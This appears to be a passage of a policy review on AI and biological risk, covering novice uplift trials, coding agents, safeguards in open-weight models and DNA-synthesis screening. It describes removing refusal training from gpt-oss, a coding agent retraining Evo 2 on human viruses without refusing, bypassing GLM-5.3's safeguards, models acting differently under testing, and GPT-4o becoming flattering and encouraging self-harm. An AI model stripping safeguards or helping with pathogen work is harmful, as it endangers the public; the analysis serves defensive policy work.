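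The AI group also got further through the tasks it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability of a real advantage at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group was also faster at growing cells, where the median participant succeeded after 31 days with AI and 45 days without. More people might have finished if the trial had lasted longer, though nobody knows whether the AI group would have gained more from the extra time.

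The result surprised most specialists. Before it was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. Their median guesses were 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were further off, guessing 30% and 40%. After learning the result, 65 people answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

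### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than on hands-on laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them was randomly assigned to work either with or without AI, usually on a single long task. People working with AI could consult several leading models from the first half of 2025. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

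Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Their figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is a ratio of odds, where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. The gain is large, but novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On practical virology questions, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored about 33% and novices with AI about 25%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results do not mean that a novice with AI would beat an expert with AI.

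The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices who could use such models. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found some of that test's questions posted online, which may explain part of the novices' advantage.

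On one test, a long virology design problem, novices did no better with AI, scoring 53% with it and 58% without. Both groups had received the main research paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding this paper was the most useful thing AI could have done. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tests may come from faster searching, which would matter less to an attacker with months to read. The participants' instructions were also incomplete, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the test is weak evidence on its own.

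In 2024, separate trials by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation found that people using AI were not significantly better at planning biological attacks. By mid-2026, researchers had published about eleven trials comparing people with and without AI, most of them on planning or answering questions. Since 2025, trials of these tasks have usually found clear gains from AI, while the few laboratory trials have found small or uncertain gains.

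### Poor hands or poor advice

The obvious explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires what biologists call tacit knowledge, meaning physical skill and judgment that are hard to put into words. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a beginner learns more from watching a technique than from reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group, who couldn't try the models, became more convinced that AI would have helped.

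Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together easy and hard skills. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that society therefore should not rely on inexperience for protection.

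Active Site's results partly support Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which the organizers had expected to be much harder. But over 80% of both groups then failed to assemble the DNA, and over 80% failed to produce the virus. Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 as evidence that laboratory skills are common. But those graduates, unlike Active Site's novices, generally had instructors to correct them.

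A reanalysis of the trial suggests that poor advice also caused many of the failures. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The researchers focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer.

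Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that only 29 people in the AI group had made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis had instead counted the 56 people who requested the correct materials, which implied a success rate of 21% and made it look as if most had failed at the laboratory bench. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones.

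They report that mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the newer models handle badly worded questions better. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose better models had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% had succeeded, the same rate as among the 29 people who did have one. About 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have finished the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the lab. Better advice also would not remove the need for skill, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

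Another possible explanation is that the participants weren't good at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Righetti points out that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they managed to grow cells, so more use without more skill might have achieved little. It is also unclear why a real attacker would be better at using AI than a paid volunteer, except that an attacker might have longer to practice.

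In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. The trial's completion rates do not measure how many novices could make a virus on their own.

### Newer models and laboratory robots

Most evidence about 2026 models in the laboratory comes from benchmarks and demonstrations that have no comparison group using only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or outperform human experts. An OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a robot in a real laboratory used to assemble DNA successfully. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. People still designed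 the experiments, did the bench work and judged the results.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer than textbook biology questions to the help Active Site's novices needed, because ordinary lab work produces unclear images and conflicting results. But a high score would not show that a novice could act on the model's interpretation.

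Automation could make a user's manual laboratory skill less important, and Hong and colleagues warn against applying their results to AI that works with laboratory automation tools. But an attacker would also need access to a robot, and a company that rents out robot time can see what its customers request. Attackers could avoid that check if robots became cheap enough to buy.

Forecasters did not expect a quick change. After learning the 2025 result, the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, or 11% if it did so in 2030. If bad advice mattered as much as Rodriguez and colleagues think, those forecasts may be too low.

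### Whether novices are the right people to test

A trained biologist can recognize bad advice, ask better questions and carry out a procedure that a novice would spoil. A little help from AI might therefore take a biologist further than a lot of help would take a novice. But biologists also have less to learn. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that how much AI helps may depend on what the user already knows, and suggests that experts in neighboring fields might use it to fill gaps in their knowledge.

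As of mid-2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of AI help for trained biologists, but planning exercises provide some evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, with AI or with only the internet. The AI group averaged 0.64 out of 1 and the internet group 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody tried to carry them out. The comparison suggests that AI helps experts write better plans, but Active Site's trial shows how much of such a gain can disappear in the laboratory.

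The risk that AI adds depends on how many people are in each group as well as how much AI helps them. In Righetti's 2025 estimate of bioterrorism risk, nearly all of the added risk came from about 900,000 newly capable science and engineering graduates. These graduates know more than most of Active Site's undergraduates and less than the biologists whom Anthropic tested. A laboratory trial with them would bear more directly on his estimate than the results from either of those groups.

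Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, which he expects to be much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success at something new is hard to define, and the work needs closer supervision because it could produce dangerous knowledge. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for over a year. He considers the shortage of capable staff a bigger obstacle than the money.

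### Coding agents and biological design tools

In most of these trials, a person asks a chatbot for advice. Coding agents, which are models that write and run programs over many steps, pose a different danger. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black discuss this danger in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They are concerned with biological design tools, which are AI models, such as AlphaFold, trained on DNA or proteins.

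Biosecurity researchers used to treat chatbots and design tools as separate problems. Chatbots might help novices do things that experts could already do, while design tools might help experts create something worse than anything in nature. Coding agents blur this distinction because they can operate a design tool for someone who does not understand it. They can also run many more designs than an expert could alone, and later they might modify existing tools or build new ones.

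Righetti and colleagues tried modifying Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data to make it worse at working with them. In March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to train it further on such viruses. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and Claude never refused. James Black, who has the relevant expertise, had needed several weeks for a similar experiment.

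This demonstration by one person had no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift. Lukosiute knew a lot about AI, but not about viruses, and she had access to published training code that did not exist when Black did his work. The modified model performed clearly better on the viruses it had trained on. Its improvement on other viruses was smaller and could have been chance (P = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues think that even the modified Evo 2 poses little risk, since other public models are already better at the tasks that matter. Their experiment is stronger evidence that a safeguard that relied on retraining being difficult had become easy to undo.

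Building a dangerous tool from scratch may be limited more by data than by programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 would cost as little as $50,000 to train on modern hardware, but the protein data it learned from cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to collect. If a harmful tool needs data that nobody has collected or published, better coding agents will not be enough to build it, and restricting access to new datasets could be effective. If public data are enough for some harmful purposes, building tools for those purposes may quickly become easier. Righetti and colleagues lean toward the view that data are a strong constraint, but they are unsure, and the answer may vary by biological problem.

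Claude Code is a closed product, so Anthropic could train it to refuse this kind of work or check who is asking, though it would have to avoid blocking the many scientists who adapt biological models for good reasons. Nobody could impose such a check on a downloaded agent that was equally good at programming.

### From trial results to decisions about control

In the earlier formula for yearly risk, *N* × *q* × *p*, these trials are mainly evidence about *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They can't measure how many people would want to try, since the volunteers came for hourly pay and a harmless project. They also cover only part of *p*, because an attacker would have to obtain materials and release a pathogen as well as make it. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents allowed for this. When they imagined a future trial in which the AI group succeeded five times as often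 as the internet group (25% against 5%), their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks. Even a perfect restriction on AI would not have stopped people like them, but a control on physical materials might have. Active Site's result weakens the case for restricting access to mid-2025 models on the grounds that they could help novices with lab work. It does not show how much those models helped trained biologists, and it is a poor guide to models that no longer make the same mistakes.

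The results don't apply directly to open-weight models, because Active Site tested only closed models and Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on them. Active Site's trial is a better guide to open models than it would otherwise be because it ran without safety classifiers, and a downloaded model has no outside filter either. Applying the results also requires an estimate of how long open models take to catch up in biology. The published lags of roughly four to seven months are for hacking and general ability. If biology is similar, open-weight models had probably matched the trial's models by the first half of 2026. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, so free models of similar ability may have become available at about the same time as the results.

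Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the trial. Righetti accepts that nobody can run a trial for every release, and proposes running one about twice a year, with quicker benchmarks in between. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. He says this reasoning does not hold for releases that a developer cannot reverse, including any publication of model weights.

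A trial of an open-weight model would have to come before its release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which is long enough to run a benchmark but not eight weeks of laboratory work. A developer could wait longer, at some commercial cost. Governments could also use the lag between closed and open models by starting a laboratory trial as soon as a stronger closed model appears. With participants and a laboratory ready, they might have results within three or four months, before most open-weight developers had caught up. They would still need a reliable way to tell whether a new open model was as capable in biology as the closed one in the trial, and benchmark scores alone have been a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

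## Which safeguards inside a model survive its release

If tests show that a model could help someone make a virus, its developer can withhold the weights or try to publish a less dangerous version. If it publishes, it can no longer rely on account bans and monitoring. It can release its filters along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch them off.

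Refusal training remains in a released model's weights, but researchers cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on how models function internally, compare safety training to a wrapper around abilities that are still there. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues removed this safeguard from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that their employer, OpenAI, released in August 2025. The model then refused nearly no unsafe requests and stayed about as capable as before. An attacker doesn't need to know how to do this, because one person can retrain a model and post it for everyone. According to Casper and colleagues, people have made thousands of open-weight text models without the original safeguards.

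Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard in a model's weights. The value of such a safeguard therefore depends on how much money, data and skill someone needs to undo it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it reads a huge collection of text. Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from that collection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered.

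Their filter first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that another model had compiled. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then checked the rest and selected which to remove. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

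O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. On subjects other than biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The filtering held up for the whole run, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the best of the later safeguards. This is useful because many honest users retrain models for their own purposes.

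The attack was small in absolute terms. It used about 0.05% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two data-center processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the text, because their own text came from biology, chemistry and hacking datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. That obstacle would stop many novices. But people who can assemble such a collection need the model's help least, and if one of them publishes the retrained model, novices can use it too.

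Filtering also fails when the information comes from outside the model. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the biology questions when given a research abstract that contained the answer. A model that can search the web may not need to have learned a fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search without the model. But human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether the same is true of large models that have learned a subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that a later safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, could stop a model from using the abstract. No combination of safeguards survived further training and outside information together.

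Removing only some of the training data on a dangerous subject may not make a model less capable in that subject. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. After such a cut, a fact that appeared in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred, so the model may still learn it.

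Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behavior. Removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably make a model harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness, unlike virology, requires no precise facts. Developers therefore still need refusal training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of their training data, and that they learn this better when the filter removes individual tokens instead of whole documents.

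### Why hacking is harder to filter

The knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus comes from a fairly small, specialized literature, and most customers would not miss it. Hacking relies on programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skill without removing defensive skill.

The best available evidence comes from Moonshot, which removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data. On the company's exploit test, the filter prevented only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. K3 may already have learned a lot about attacks in its original training, so a filter applied from the start might do more.

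Models can also learn to hack by practicing instead of reading. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, that every improvement came from later training, and that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Filtering the base model's training text could not have removed a skill that the model learned later by trial and error. But Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, although according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not planned for so much progress at building exploits. The case therefore does not prove that ordinary programming practice is enough to make a model a good hacker.

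OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues trained the model specifically on hacking challenges and saw at most a slight improvement. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. If hacking depends this much on general competence, a developer may be unable to make a released model much worse at hacking without also making it worse at programming.

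### Training a model to resist change

Unlearning methods try to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it, and tamper-resistant training tries to stop later training from bringing it back. Developers often report that these defenses withstand training on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the defenses, even the best last only several hundred training steps. One reason is that developers usually prepare for a narrow range of attacks, and attackers can use others. Defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

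O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had another model rewrite thousands of papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess well.

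A newer method starts earlier, with the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

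| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the tokens the model was trained on, and an attacker could process them very cheaply. The trend is more encouraging, because suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with each increase in model size. However, the largest model is hundreds of times smaller than GLM-5.3, and it also lost some knowledge of ordinary biology.

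These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which look much better for filtering, because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about their content.

### Making a capability removable

Filtering forces a developer to choose before training what to leave out, and every user gets the same gaps. A vaccine company that wants help with virology would need a separately trained model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative. The researchers, mostly from AE Studio and Anthropic, added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always changes, while the shared part of the model changes only some of the time. Deleting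 the module afterward removes most of what the model learned about virology.

Researchers tested removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In a model of 800 million parameters, deleting modules gave nearly the same results as training separate filtered models, using a fifth of the computing power. The method also worked better with imperfect labels, which matters because no filter recognizes every relevant document. When only half the documents had labels, a filtered model still predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through.

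A developer could keep the complete model on its own service for vetted laboratories and publish a version without the virology module. It could make this choice after testing the finished model. But to obtain the complete model, a thief would then need to steal only the missing module, which had about 49 million parameters in this experiment.

Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and both filtering and their own method removed subjects more thoroughly from larger models. Their attempts to restore the knowledge used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of it. They did not study the effects of further training to follow instructions or complete tasks. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, so the experiment does not show that a developer could detach the kind of skill that GLM-5.3 gained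 from practice. They acknowledge that closely entangled abilities may be impossible to separate.

### Testing for the worst case

Most developers of open-weight models test the version they publish, although an attacker may use a modified one. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of over $1 million, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one copy on biology with web browsing and another on hacking.

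They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. The hacking version scored below o3 on every set of hacking challenges, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI published the weights after its safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions fell short of High, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

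This was a much better test than checking whether the published model refuses bad requests, but it could not establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the biology documents that had been filtered out, which they thought might have helped. Methods also improve after a release, as the weekend retraining of Evo 2 with a coding agent suggests.

A developer with enough money and staff can do this kind of testing without a government's help, but few have. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

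### Delayed and tiered release

Developers often learn about a model's problems only after people start using it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how a limited group uses it while it can still be withdrawn.

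Z.ai did a short version of this when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Axios reported that the company admitted it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model afterward.

If a partner found a serious flaw on the first day of the two-week hold, its maintainer might have a patch ready by the time the weights came out, but most users would not have time to install it. The hold did not produce lasting safeguards either, since Anthropic later got around them with simple techniques. By then anyone could download the model. Its page has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month, along with 37 compressed versions made by other people.

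Z.ai could have kept lasting limits on GLM-5.3 by selling it only through its own service, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest hacking models, but then it would not have been an open-weight model. Some technical compromises would keep part of this control. A developer could publish most of a model and run the rest on its own computers. The model would be slower because the two parts have to communicate for every token, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only with its cooperation, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only tens of millions.

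### Thresholds and small steps

Some developers promise not to release a model that crosses a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal obligation. Zhang describes these frameworks as if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company adds stated protections, which may include not releasing it. British and American government bodies have recognized that withholding a model's weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to do it.

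Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who should publish weights only after credible evidence that they can manage the risks. This rule is sensible because publication is irreversible, but the evidence may be hard to get. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If no test can supply the evidence for highly capable models, the rule amounts to a ban on publishing them.

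Developers can also argue that a release adds little to what people already have. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and found that on most tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well. The comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advantage, because OpenAI modified gpt-oss to be dangerous but left the other models unmodified. Withholding gpt-oss would have denied many users a useful model while protecting few people.

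Wallace and colleagues nevertheless share the worry that small steps add up. If, to use invented numbers, each new model were 5% better at some dangerous task than the best one already available, ability at that task would nearly double after 14 releases. All 14 models could still pass if each developer assessed only its own model's 5% improvement.

A developer can avoid this by also setting an absolute limit, or by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date. Either method has to prevent the release of the first model that crosses the threshold, because withholding the second achieves much less. Comparisons with closed models need similar care, because an open-weight model that only equals o3 today will still be in circulation after OpenAI has restricted or retired o3.

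### When one developer declines

A willing developer can take all of these measures without a central authority. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computing power for training, so a company might adopt something similar voluntarily, although a company that sells to biologists would make its model somewhat less useful to them. A company gives up much more by withholding a finished model, because it loses the benefits of open release that it had trained the model for.

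The measures protect the public only if other developers take them too, because attackers can choose which model to download. If nine of ten equally capable developers filter out virology and the tenth does not, an attacker can use the tenth model. When Moonshot released the filtered K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already available and scored higher on the exploit test. Moonshot's filtering lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points, but lowered the highest score available to an attacker by less than five.

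Filtering is more effective when the developers who don't filter are behind those who do. If the best unfiltered model is six months behind the filtered ones, attackers may have to wait about six months for equally capable help. The leading developers' choices therefore matter most, especially for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

Developers' practices vary widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detecting individual harms to future training. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They also noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

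Outsiders also have trouble checking what a developer has done. O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading companies that mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had tested the result. Independent testers could check by trying to restore the missing knowledge, but they would need the weights before the public got them. A government could require developers to give testers that access, as part of the mandatory testing Amodei wants, and could forbid release if a model failed. But Amodei acknowledges that such tests would have to be global.

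## Which controls outside the model still work after release

Once someone has an altered copy of a capable model, safeguards built into the original no longer restrain that person. Any other control must work against someone who has an unrestricted copy on a private computer. Banning user accounts does not, because this person needs no account. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues that usage limits, watermarks and monitoring also fail. Locking a laboratory still works. People who fear concentrated power may object to some of the controls that still work, depending on who has to run them.

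### Screening DNA orders

An attacker with good instructions for making a virus still has to make it. Righetti and colleagues conclude that physical chokepoints become more important when people can easily get around digital safeguards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers synthetic DNA the most useful of these chokepoints currently. According to its *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic DNA or RNA, and only a few companies in a few countries can make complex genes.

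In screening, software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. A vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, so a match does not prove bad intent, and somebody has to review it.

Suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In 2006, a Guardian reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment. The supplier had not screened the order because it was under 100 letters long, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*. In 2009, five large suppliers formed a consortium and wrote a shared screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

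On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also verify their customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

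However, the policy does not cover private buyers, and a terrorist is unlikely to seek federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private buyers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go further. It would require the Commerce Department to make gene suppliers screen all their orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, so a later president could still revise the only federal rules.

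American rules may also influence suppliers abroad. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Suppliers without American customers would not have this incentive.

IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, if attackers can't tell which ones don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030, with 90% of suppliers recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognize a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of success, and one who needs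 three such orders from different suppliers has about a 2% chance. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid these odds by ordering from them.

The new policy may make it easier to find suppliers that don't screen orders. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A company that isn't on the list might still screen its orders, but the list would narrow the search.

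Screening can also miss dangerous orders at approved suppliers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warns that someone could order many short pieces of DNA from different companies and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). This takes skill, and over 80% of the novices in Active Site's trial failed to assemble DNA, but a trained biologist would have less difficulty. Suppliers could detect split orders by comparing the orders they receive, though this would centralize the system further.

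Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are another gap. Under the new policy, new machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told reporters that this leaves out the many machines already in use, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back. In a separate report on these machines, IFP proposes cryptographic methods that would allow central screening even without a network connection, and a standard way to screen purchases of the chemicals the machines use. Screening those purchases could also cover older machines, which can't print DNA without the chemicals.

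Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers, but AI biological design tools may produce proteins that work similarly and have different sequences. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A watermark could help a supplier recognize designs from a trusted tool. But an attacker could use a tool that adds no watermark, so suppliers also need software that can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. NTI wants the government to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

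Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, so even perfect screening would not cover every route to a dangerous pathogen.

### Hosting companies and rented processors

Someone who downloads a very large model may still need to rent the hardware to run it. A hosting company that runs the model and returns its answers can see requests, filter them and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. A company that only rents out processors usually sees less, because it knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but not necessarily what they use it for.

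Both kinds of company can verify a customer's identity, check it against sanctions lists and ask about unusually large orders. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Running a finished model can take far less computing power than training one, so rules aimed at large training runs would miss many people who misuse a downloaded model.

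Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. The argument is most convincing for attacks that need many copies of a model at once. AISI estimated that a long hacking run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost $460,000, which a hosting company would probably notice. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19, they would cost only $11,900. One person who wants advice about a virus might spend even less, so checks on large customers offer little protection in biology.

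Attackers can also use hacked accounts, find a foreign host that doesn't vet its customers, or buy their own hardware, which no cloud company can check.

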